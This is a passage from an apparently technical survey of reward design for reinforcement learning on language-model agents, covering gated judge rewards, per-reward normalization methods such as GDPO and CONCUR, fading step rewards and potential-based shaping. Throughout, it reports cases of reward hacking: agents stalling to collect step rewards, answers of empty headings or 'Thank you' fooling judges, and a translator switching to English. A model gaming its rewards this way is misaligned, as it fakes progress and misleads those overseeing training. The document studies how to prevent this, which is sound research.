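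The run with a threshold of 10 also supports a less favorable reading, that the gate may have helped mostly by keeping the step rewards from interfering with training. The model almost never solved a task, so the gate almost never let step rewards through, and the run was close to training on the outcome reward alone. The agent still learned to submit and edit more often. The outcome reward could have taught this by itself because it gave different kinds of failure different scores. Sun and colleagues did not train a model on the outcome reward alone, which would have shown whether this reading is right. In a later comparison, gating only matched plain outcome training.

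The two rates are also weak evidence that the agent repaired the bug. An agent with a threshold of −1 can earn 5.0 by searching for 14 turns and submitting an empty patch, which raises the completion rate. The modification rate counts any change to the repository, including one that makes the bug worse.

A gate this loose can still be useful if passing it leads to a better reward. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, train agents that produce spreadsheets, reports and data files. An attempt that doesn't produce the required files in a valid format gets zero. If the files are valid, a simulated user grades their content against a list of criteria. An agent that passes this gate with a carelessly made file still gets a low grade, whereas Sun and colleagues' agent got 0.4 for every turn.

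### Gates that require a correct solution

Some researchers set the gate at full correctness, so that a judge's scores only affect the comparison between successful attempts. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCode*, did this for short programming problems. The model reasons about a problem and then writes one program, without tools or a repository. Its reward is

R = format + tests + (judge's score, if every test passes)

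The format and test rewards are each 0 or 1, and the judge scores the reasoning between 0 and 1. The reasoning gets no credit if the program fails any test.

To train the judge, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write a line of reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The judge learned to prefer the better version in each pair. It was still weak, picking the better one in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs of real reasoning, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4-Turbo did about as well, at 63.7%.

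Even so, the gated scores helped. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% across the coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training with rewards for format and tests alone, and 58.5% with the gated judge added. On one benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the model trained with the judge wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the one trained without it, so it wasn't padding its reasoning to raise its score from the judge.

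Part of the benefit may come from easy problems. When all attempts in a group pass the tests, they normally receive the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. The judge's scores can differ between these attempts, so the model can keep learning from problems it already solves reliably. A mistake by the judge does limited damage here because every attempt it compares is correct.

Fan and colleagues also tried two looser rules for the first 500 training steps. One added the judge's full score to every attempt's reward. The score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the model's performance stagnated, a clear sign of reward hacking. The other multiplied the judge's score by the share of tests passed, so a program that passed 80% of its tests got 80% of the score. This worked better than the first rule but worse than the strict gate.

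A gate based on the share of tests passed would be much looser in a real repository. In the Dask example, an agent that changed nothing would have passed 99.6% of the tests and received nearly the full score for its reasoning. To avoid this, a designer would have to count only the fail-to-pass tests, but few tasks have enough of those to make the share meaningful.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared gates more directly. Its model reads a programming problem and a faulty solution, then writes a test that exposes the fault. The test's input must make the faulty program give a wrong output, and its expected output must be correct. The model works in three steps: it analyzes the bug, designs an input and predicts the correct output.

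A trained judge scores each step. To label its training data, Gan and colleagues completed each partial solution eight times and measured how much each step changed the success rate. They kept only solutions whose labels all matched a second language model's judgments. The judge was 77% accurate on 450 step labels that people had checked.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the judge's scores counting under different conditions, and tested it on 437 tasks.

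| When the judge's scores count | Tests that meet both conditions |
|---|---|
| Never | 25.2% |
| Always | 23.3% |
| When the test meets at least one condition | 24.0% |
| When the test meets both conditions | 27.7% |

Without a strict gate, the judge's scores did not help and may have hurt. The difference between "never" and "always" is eight tasks, which could be chance. The model trained with the strict gate solved 19 more tasks than the one trained with no gate, which is stronger evidence, though each figure comes from a single training run. Training with the strict gate also beat outcome-only training on two other benchmarks and with a smaller model.

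In one answer, the ungated model exploited the judge by keeping all the required headings but writing only "Logical flaw." under the bug analysis and leaving the test design blank. The judge had been trained on real reasoning and could not reliably score an empty step. The mathematics judge that gave full marks to "Thank you" had the same weakness.

The middle option did poorly because one of its conditions is easy to meet. A model can choose a simple input, predict its output correctly and never trigger the bug. The untrained model met at least one condition in about 52% of its tests. After ordinary outcome training, it met at least one in about 94%, so a gate at this level would be open almost all the time. Gan and colleagues kept their threshold fixed, but a threshold that excludes many attempts at the start of training can exclude almost none by the end.

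### A gate that opens gradually

Verma used a smooth gate for the search agent whose reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This 4-billion-parameter model answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Its original reward added five parts:

- F1, which here measures the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1
- a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supports
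- a penalty for each tool call
- a penalty for repeated searches
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the average share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward climbed to about 0.50. The agent also appeared to be doing well by other measures, and the retrieved text supported about 88% of its answers. Verma first suspected that long attempts were running out of space and doubled the limit, but the collapse happened again at step 1,416.

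The new reward multiplies the bonus and penalties by a factor that depends on F1:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × B

B is the bonus minus the three penalties, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. If B is 0.3, a completely wrong answer now earns 0 instead of 0.3, and a perfect answer earns 1.22 instead of 1.3.

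Verma gives two reasons for preferring this to an all-or-nothing gate. The better one is that a nearly right answer gets some credit for being well supported, so the agent can learn good habits before it gets many answers completely right. The other is that the reward stays differentiable, which doesn't matter for GRPO because it never differentiates the reward.

When the answer is wrong, the formula removes the penalties along with the bonus. An agent that gives a wrong answer scores 0 whether it ran one search or twenty identical ones. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, almost nothing discourages the agent from wasting tool calls. A designer could avoid this by applying the penalties to every attempt and withholding only the bonus when the answer is wrong.

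Verma reports that the hacking stopped after this change, but the tests of the change are incomplete. When Verma removed the gate from the final version, the agent did worse and its performance declined but did not collapse, so other safeguards in that version must also have helped. A run that used F1 alone did collapse, and the agent made many needless searches. Of the runs meant to test the individual parts of B, one ran out of memory, one stopped early and one had not started. The size of the improvement is also unclear, because two evaluations of the best gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%.

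### Strict gates on hard tasks

A strict gate guards well against reward hacking, but it helps little on hard tasks because few attempts pass it. Verma warns that if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate cuts off all the extra rewards and the model again has nothing to learn from.

The problem begins well before successes disappear completely. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, all the failures score the same, and a judge adds a bonus to the successful attempt. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.9. The judge's score makes no difference unless at least two attempts succeed. A group of eight has at least two successes 63% of the time when the success rate is 25%, but only 6% of the time when it is 5% and 0.3% when it is 1%.

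This limits how far the results for short programming problems apply to software repair. Before training, the model that Fan and colleagues used already scored 88.4% on HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems. The model that Sun and colleagues used solved 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified. For a model that weak, giving step rewards only when the solution is fully correct adds almost nothing to training on outcome rewards alone.

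If the designer lowers the threshold, more attempts earn step rewards, but most of them are failures. The step rewards then determine which failures the model learns to imitate. With the threshold of 0 that Sun and colleagues used, if every patch in a group failed, training would favor the attempt with the most valid tool calls. They don't report how long the attempts were, so it is unclear whether their agent learned to pad them. A low threshold is therefore safe only if the step rewards favor promising failures over those that merely contain many tool calls.

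Another approach is to keep the strict gate and get information about failures elsewhere. Fan and colleagues combined their gated judge with an outcome reward that varies with the kind of failure. A program got 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. After 400 training steps, the combination scored 27.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 25.3% for the gated judge and 24.1% for the graded outcome reward. The gain came from easy and medium problems. On hard problems, the combination scored 6.9%, below both other versions.

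Gan and colleagues acknowledge that their strict gate gives failed attempts no feedback on individual steps. They separately handle failures in which the model found an input that triggers the bug but predicted the wrong output. They give a copy of the model the correct output, then train the original model to match the copy's token probabilities without being given that output. This training used only about 8% to 12% of attempts, but it raised the share of tests that met both conditions from 25.2% to 28.4% without any step scores. Adding the gated step scores raised the share to 28.8%, a difference of two tasks. The smaller model gained more from the combination.

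This method requires failed attempts that a program can verify are partly correct. A similar case in repository repair might be an agent that writes a test reproducing the reported bug but fails to fix the bug.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, reverse the condition. They use a judge's step scores only when no attempt in the group succeeds:

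- If some attempts succeed and others fail, the model learns only from whether its answers are right.
- If every attempt fails, the model learns only from the judge's step scores.
- If every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing from that group.

The reasoning is that a program that checks answers is more trustworthy than a trained judge, so the judge should have no influence when the program scores the attempts differently. Yang and colleagues follow a similar rule when they rank failed attempts by how much new information the agent found.

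The method targets a common problem, which is that a model often fails every attempt at a task. Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Before training, it failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in a standard set and 82.9% of those in a harder one. After one pass of ordinary GRPO training, it still failed every attempt on 39.9% and 78.2%.

They also tested versions that used the judge on every group. The table gives the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks.

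| What the model learns from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 24.8% |
| One judge score per solution, in every group | 10.0% |
| One judge score per solution, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Judge's step scores, in every group | 21.7% |
| Judge's step scores, only when all attempts fail | 27.8% |

A judge that ruined training when it scored every group became mildly helpful when it scored only the failed ones. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20% over ordinary training, but this is an average of relative changes. The average score rose by only 3.0 points, and most of that came from one small benchmark, AMC. A variant of GRPO that uses no judge and only corrects a bias in the algorithm reached 26.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain from the judge was 1.6 points.

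The method can also favor some steps over others that the judge rated equally. It gives each step the sum of the judge's scores from that step onward, then compares this sum with the sums for all other steps in the group. Cheng and colleagues had found that such sums can make a good judge harmful. Suppose that two attempts fail, one with four steps and one with eight, and that the judge gives every step 0.5. The first step of the long attempt gets an advantage of +1.90, and the first step of the short one gets +0.08. The last step of each gets −1.29. The update therefore favors the opening of the longer attempt and discourages both final answers.

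Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. They argue that this rules out a common form of reward hacking. But the proof doesn't cover a judge that scores every *step* too generously, because the extra points add up to more in a longer attempt.

Their experiments suggest that hacking declined. They trained models on problems that the small model still failed in every attempt after one pass of ordinary GRPO training. A second judge, which was not used in training, then scored the results. The model trained on one judge score per solution got 0.51 from the training judge and 0.03 from the second judge. The model trained with step scores got 0.20 and 0.14, so the judges agreed more closely about its reasoning. But the two models solved almost the same share of these problems, 1.7%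 and 1.6%.

Training on those hard problems did carry over to other benchmarks. A model trained on them with ordinary GRPO averaged 14.9%, and one trained with step scores averaged 24.7%. The model therefore learned something useful from the judge's scores, even though they rarely led to correct answers on the hardest problems.

Agrawal and colleagues tested only mathematics and say the method still needs testing on code, tool use and long tasks. It may run into trouble in software because it relies on the judge for the problems where the judge is least accurate. In their measurements, the judge's scores matched correctness fairly well on a standard mathematics benchmark but poorly on the hardest set, where many correct solutions got low scores. A weak software agent would also fail nearly every group, so training would depend on the judge's scores most of the time. If the step scores came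 from rules like those of Sun and colleagues, this gate would apply them to the same kind of attempts from which their agent learned to search until its turns ran out.

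## Keeping easy rewards from outweighing the hard one

A gate decides which rewards an attempt receives, but the training algorithm still has to turn them into a single advantage. Even with a small weight, an easy secondary reward can outweigh the hard one at this stage. Plain GRPO adds up each attempt's rewards and then normalizes the totals within the group. Several newer methods change the order of these steps or limit how much a secondary reward can affect the result.

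### What adding up the rewards hides

Suppose an agent makes two attempts at each task, and each attempt earns 1 point for passing the tests and 1 point for being short. The table compares GRPO with a method that normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results.

| First attempt earns | Second attempt earns | Totals | GRPO | Each reward normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Short | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
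| Nothing | Short and passes | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Short | Short and passes | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Short | Passes | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO gives the same advantages in the first three rows, so an attempt that is only short is reinforced as strongly as one that is short and also solves the task. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a two-attempt example like this one in *GDPO* to argue for normalizing each reward before summing them. Their method then normalizes the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

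In the last row, an attempt that only passes the tests gets no more credit than one that is only short, because the two normalized rewards cancel. With two equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1, this happens whenever every attempt in a group has the same total, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO can tell attempts apart in such groups. The designer still has to specify that passing the tests matters more than being short.

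Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO made correct calls 32.8% of the time and used the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, probably because the reward for correct calls ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

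### The reward with the widest spread dominates

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalizing each reward before adding them together. The paper proves that when rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. Normalizing first makes both correlations 0.71.

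In an experiment comparing GRPO with MO-GRPO, models were trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The model trained with GRPO began to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. The same model trained with MO-GRPO kept translating into Japanese.

The same calculation helps explain why Sun and colleagues' agent stopped submitting its work. In the earlier example of four failed attempts, the step rewards have a standard deviation of 1.75 and the outcome rewards only 0.83.

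| Attempt | Step rewards | Outcome reward | Advantage, added first | Advantage, normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing patch on turn 5 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.10 | +0.19 |
| Empty patch on turn 8 | 3.2 | −1 | −0.89 | −0.33 |
| No submission | 6.0 | −2 | +1.00 | +0.07 |
| No submission | 6.0 | −2 | +1.00 | +0.07 |

Normalizing first removes most of the incentive not to submit, but the two rewards then nearly cancel, which leaves little to learn from. Doubling the weight of the outcome reward as well gives the failing patch +1.70 and the attempts without a submission −0.84. This works only because the outcomes differ. In a group where every patch fails, the step rewards would still determine the whole update.

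Verma tried normalizing each of the five parts of the search agent's reward separately within the group, but none of the four versions matched the agent trained with the smooth gate and a single total reward. One version failed to improve, one crashed, one ran out of memory at about step 213, and one had learned nothing by step 250. Verma's book calls this method GDPO but presents it as distinct from the method of the same name by Liu and colleagues.

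Verma's explanation is that the rewards were too closely related. An agent that searches more tends to find better support for its answer but is also penalized more for searching, so the normalized rewards partly cancel. Also, the gate already made the other rewards depend on accuracy. Dilution probably contributed too. Ichihara and colleagues' formula gives each of five equally weighted, uncorrelated rewards a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage, so accuracy would matter no more than avoiding repeated searches. Verma calls the four runs a clean negative result, but two of them ended in technical failures.

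### Smaller weights and gates

One way to protect the hard reward is to give the easy one a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and up to 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier to learn than answering correctly. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

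Reducing the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made almost no difference, changing the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME competition problems. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The smaller reductions had little effect partly because, with GRPO, the weight cancels out whenever the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

Liu and colleagues then added a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers.

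| Length reward goes to | Algorithm | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| All short answers | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| All short answers | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Short correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| Short correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

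The gate protected accuracy on AIME with both algorithms, but it raised the five-benchmark average only with GDPO. Only the model trained with both the gate and GDPO scored higher on AIME than the untrained model. Once the gate was in place, lowering the weight steadily increased the share of long answers, as a designer would expect.

*LongTraceRL* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a gate when training a model to answer questions about long documents. The model earned a secondary reward for meeting a list of criteria, and the gate limited that reward to correct answers. Without the gate, the average score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, although the combined reward ended higher. The model in that run tended to list names from the documents that looked like parts of the answer.

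### Penalties for correct answers

A gate controls what wrong answers can earn, but the secondary reward still determines how correct answers compare. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which all eight answers in a group are correct and one has a secondary score 0.01 lower than the others. The correctness reward is the same for all eight, so it adds nothing to their advantages. Normalization magnifies the 0.01 difference, and the slightly worse answer gets a large negative advantage of −2.47.

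In another group, four answers are correct with full secondary scores and four are wrong, so the gate gives the wrong ones no secondary reward. Each wrong answer gets −1.87, counting both rewards. A correct answer that is slightly too long can therefore receive a larger penalty than a wrong answer. These figures are for GDPO before it normalizes across the batch. GRPO has the same problem, with a penalty of −2.47 for the long correct answer and −0.94 for a wrong one. Groups with only correct answers are common late in training. In the last 20 steps of one run, they made up 16% of the mathematics groups used for updates.

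Another problem arises when the main reward has more than two values. Suppose a program that passes 60% of its tests gets through the gate and earns 1.0 for being short. Its total reward is 1.6, which is higher than the 1.2 for a longer program that passes every test but earns only 0.2 for length.

CONCUR changes the secondary reward's normalized scores as little as possible so that they meet two conditions:

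- An answer with a higher main reward never gets a lower secondary score.
- All answers with the maximum main reward get the same secondary score.

If z is the list of normalized secondary scores for a group and C contains every list that meets both conditions, the new scores are

ẑ = argmin over v in C of ‖v − z‖²

So ẑ is the list in C closest to z. To find it, the program averages the scores of all answers with the maximum main reward, then averages neighboring scores that are in the wrong order. The table shows an example with four programs that all pass the gate.

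| Program | Tests passed | Secondary reward | Normalized | After CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | −0.39 | −0.77 |
| B | 80% | 0.4 | −1.16 | −0.77 |
| C | 100% | 1.0 | +1.16 | +0.77 |
| D | 100% | 0.8 | +0.39 | +0.77 |

The secondary reward can no longer favor A over B or C over D. It still favors C and D over A and B, which agrees with the test results.

### When it is better to drop the secondary rewards

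Leng and colleagues trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, short programs, instruction following and writing. Each task had a gated reward for length, and writing also had one for quality. The table gives the average score on 15 benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.7 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.3 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

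CONCUR beat both older methods on every model, with its largest gains in mathematics. GDPO did worse than GRPO on two of the three models, which weakens the case that normalizing rewards separately is enough.

Leng and colleagues also trained each model with GDPO after removing all the gated rewards. Mathematics scores rose by more than seven points, but writing scores fell by more than four. CONCUR had a higher overall average than this approach on all three models, although on OLMo-3-7B, removing the rewards scored higher than CONCUR in both mathematics and programming. Halving the weights instead of removing the rewards recovered much less of the gain in mathematics, because even with a small weight, the secondary reward alone determines the training signal when every answer is correct.

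For software repair, CONCUR may offer little beyond training on the outcome reward alone. When the main reward is only pass or fail and there is one secondary reward, CONCUR treats all successes alike, and the gate treats all failures alike. In a group with both successes and failures, the secondary reward can only make the update larger, at most doubling it. In a group with only successes or only failures, the secondary reward contributes nothing. Learning from differences between failed repairs would require another method.

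It is also unclear whether reward differences between correct answers should always be removed. Fan and colleagues improved a programming model by letting a judge score the reasoning behind correct programs. Leng and colleagues mostly used length rewards, which are a poor measure of whether the model reasoned well. Ranking correct answers may help when the secondary reward measures something useful and hurt when it only measures length.

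### Fading out the step reward

A designer can also change the weight of step rewards during training, using them to teach basic skills and then removing them before the agent learns to exploit them. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this on an agent that edits film trailers. Choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions are separate types of task. The last is the longest, taking more than 60 turns on average after ordinary outcome training.

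They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks. A language model scored each turn, and separate programs and judges scored the finished work. The advantage of turn t was

A_t = A_outcome + λ × A_step,t

The algorithm normalized the two parts separately, comparing each turn's score with scores for the same turn number in other attempts. One version kept the weight λ at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it at 0.5 until update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30 and trained on outcomes alone after that.

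| Training | Average score | Score on longest task | Attempts cut off | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| Fixed step-reward weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| Fading step-reward weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more footage and reasoned longer, but it often used up its budget before delivering anything. Separate normalization and a weight below 1 did not prevent this. Sun and colleagues' agent failed in much the same way, although its step rewards came from simple rules.

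Fading the weight greatly reduced the damage. The agent still inspected far more footage than one trained on outcomes alone, but it finished most of its attempts. Nearly all its advantage over outcome-only training came from the longest task. On the other three types of task, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that step scores help more on the longest task because its attempts mix many good and bad turns, which an outcome reward cannot tell apart.

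The comparison makes fading look somewhat easier than it is in practice. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a designer starting a new task wouldn't have that information. They also compared the final version of each model, so stopping the fixed-weight run early might have preserved some of its gains.

Fading also requires the outcome reward to be informative by the time the step reward disappears. The trailer agent received graded scores between 0 and 1, so unfinished skills could earn partial credit. A weak software agent with a pass-or-fail reward might still fail every attempt at that point, which would leave it nothing to learn from.

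### Methods tested on software agents

None of the experiments on GDPO, MO-GRPO, CONCUR and fading weights included multi-turn software tasks. The programming problems in Liu et al. and Leng et al. each require a single program, with no repository to search or edit. Other teams have trained repository agents using different ways of limiting secondary rewards.

Cui and colleagues don't normalize step rewards across attempts, because turn 12 of one attempt may be a search while turn 12 of another is an edit, so comparing their scores means little. Normalization can also introduce a length-related bias and make the scale of one reward depend on the other. Instead, they add small step rewards directly to an outcome advantage that always lies between −1 and 1. A step reward of 0.05 stays 0.05 even when every attempt fails, whereas GRPO would enlarge it.

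*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a secondary score only to divide credit among successful attempts. A grading agent inspects the patches, runs checks and ranks the successful ones by quality. Suppose two of four attempts pass the tests. Each success starts with an advantage of +0.5 and each failure with −0.5. If the grader gives the weaker patch half weight, the successes get +0.5 and +0.25. The algorithm then scales these up to +0.67 and +0.33, which restores their original total of 1.

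The scaling seems to matter, because when Dong and colleagues only reduced the credit for weaker patches, attempts quickly grew longer and test results became unstable. With the full method, a 310-billion-parameter model solved more long software tasks later in training than one trained on test results alone, and it used fewer turns. A successful attempt always keeps a positive advantage, so it cannot receive the kind of penalty that Leng and colleagues describe. The method also discards groups in which every attempt succeeds. Its main drawback is the grader, which takes about ten minutes per group.

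In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the rewards of failed attempts instead. After each group of attempts, the model in training judges which of two failed attempts made more progress, repeating this for different pairs. It sees the reference patch while judging but not while working on the task. The comparisons add between −0.15 and +0.15 to each failed attempt's reward of 0, so a failure always scores below a success, which gets 1. In a group with only failures, though, dividing by the standard deviation would still magnify these small differences.

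A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 31.0% when trained on test results alone. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the gain did not come simply from making the rewards differ. Some of the gain may come from the reference patch, which gives the judge information that the tests do not. Wu and colleagues also got 32.0% by ranking only the successful attempts and 33.1% by ranking both successful and failed ones. Their model failed about two thirds of the benchmark tasks, so it probably had more failures than successes to compare during training. A stronger model would have more successful attempts to rank, which may be why Dong and colleagues saw a clearer benefit from ranking them.

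## Rewarding measured progress

Step rewards for activity, such as running a valid command, don't measure whether the agent is closer to a repair. A designer can instead reward only changes in a number that measures progress, so an agent that undoes its own work loses the reward it earned.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when rewards for measured progress leave the agent's best strategy unchanged. The guarantee of its method, potential-based shaping, depends on what happens when an attempt ends. The main software method inspired by it keeps only part of that guarantee.

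### Rewards that cancel around a loop

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) explains the problem with a bicycle on a short road. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without a time limit, it can get more points this way than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998 when they rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

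The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With no discount (γ = 1), if the four positions on the road have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward earns 3 extra points and a move back loses 3, so a loop earns nothing extra.

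The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. With γ = 1, the extra rewards for an attempt with N steps add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, so with a discount the added rewards sum to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Every strategy then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the best strategy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, no other kind of added reward preserves the best strategy in every task.

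The potential doesn't have to be accurate. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) tested four potentials on a task with three states, including a deliberately misleading one up to 20 times as large as the real reward. The best strategy was the same each time. A bad potential can still slow learning. According to Klassen, a good one approximates the highest reward the agent can expect from each state. For a repair agent, that is roughly its chance of solving the task from its current state. Nobody knows this chance, so designers use something they can measure, such as how many tests pass.

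### What changes when attempts end

Software attempts end, so the potential of the last state stays in the total reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this affects an agent that must choose between two endings. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With no discount and a starting potential of zero, the agent gets a total of 1,000 for the first and 110 for the second, so it learns to choose the worse ending.

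Grześ restores the guarantee by setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including at a turn limit. The last step then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up. Yi and Song (2026) prove the same condition in *HARNESSMDP* for language-model agents with a limited number of steps.

This condition would have stopped the agent of Sun and colleagues from stalling. Their reward of 0.4 for each valid command can be written as the change in a potential equal to 0.4 times the number of valid commands so far. That potential was not reset to zero at the end, so a longer attempt earned more. With a final potential of zero, 15 searches would have earned no more than five. Writing a reward as a change in potential therefore does not by itself prevent stalling if the potential can keep growing and is not reset at the end.

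The condition also makes shaping much less useful for GRPO. If the potential is zero at the start and the end, the step rewards in every attempt add up to zero, and GRPO compares only the totals. Crediting each turn with all the rewards from that turn onward doesn't solve the problem, because the shaping then contributes −Φ(s), where s is the state before the turn. That term is the same whatever the agent does next, so it can make updates less noisy but can't favor one action over another on average. A designer who wants the model to learn from partial progress in failed attempts has to give up some of the guarantee.

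The size of the potential also matters, because it is subtracted from the reward at the last step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) keeps the potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the total reward for the final step is always positive. With a potential above 1, that total would be negative, which could slow learning even though finishing the task would still be the best strategy.

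### Bonuses for steps and milestones

Most step rewards in practice are simple bonuses that are not subtracted later. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bonus given at every step can favor longer attempts or delay the end of the task. An agent can collect a one-time milestone bonus only once, but the bonus can still change which attempts the agent prefers. Yi and Song prove that rewarding a type of action, such as checking or revising, can also change the best strategy, because an agent may then check work that doesn't need it.

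Bonuses without a guarantee can still work very well. Wang, Tang and colleagues had a language model write step rewards for a puzzle in which an agent finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. The agent succeeded 2.3% of the time without added rewards and 97.6% of the time after the language model revised its rewards using data from short training runs. One check flagged any run with an average reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%, the pattern that reward hacking produces. The gain was large partly because the puzzle has obvious milestones that a program can easily detect.

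### Measuring progress in a repository

Cui and colleagues designed SWE-MILE, a method inspired by potential-based shaping, for agents that work on real code. It measures progress in two ways, using information that comes with each training task.

The *navigation potential* measures how many of the relevant files, usually those the reference patch changes, the agent has seen. A file scores 0.2 when its path appears in the agent's search results and 1 when the agent has seen its contents. The potential is the average score over all relevant files. A file's score never falls, so opening it again earns nothing. A failed attempt to open a file also earns nothing.

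The *verification potential* measures the state of the hidden tests:

Φ_veri = p − 0.1 × [b > 0] − 0.5 × b

Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that the agent has broken. The term in brackets is 1 if the agent has broken any pass-to-pass test and 0 otherwise. Without this fixed penalty, breaking one test among hundreds would barely change the score.

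Separating the two kinds of tests solves the problem with partial credit in the Dask example, where repairing half the bug barely changed the share of tests passed. The same repair would raise the verification potential from 0 to 0.5.

The total potential is 0.05 times the first part plus 0.2 times the second, so it can't exceed 0.25. The step reward r_t is the change in this total on turn t. Because a correct edit usually depends on an earlier search, each turn also receives a share of later step rewards, which Cui and colleagues call backward credit:

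C_t = r_t + 0.2 × (0.9 r_(t+1) + 0.81 r_(t+2) + 0.729 r_(t+3) + …)

A turn with badly formatted output loses another 0.25. The algorithm adds C_t to the attempt's outcome advantage.

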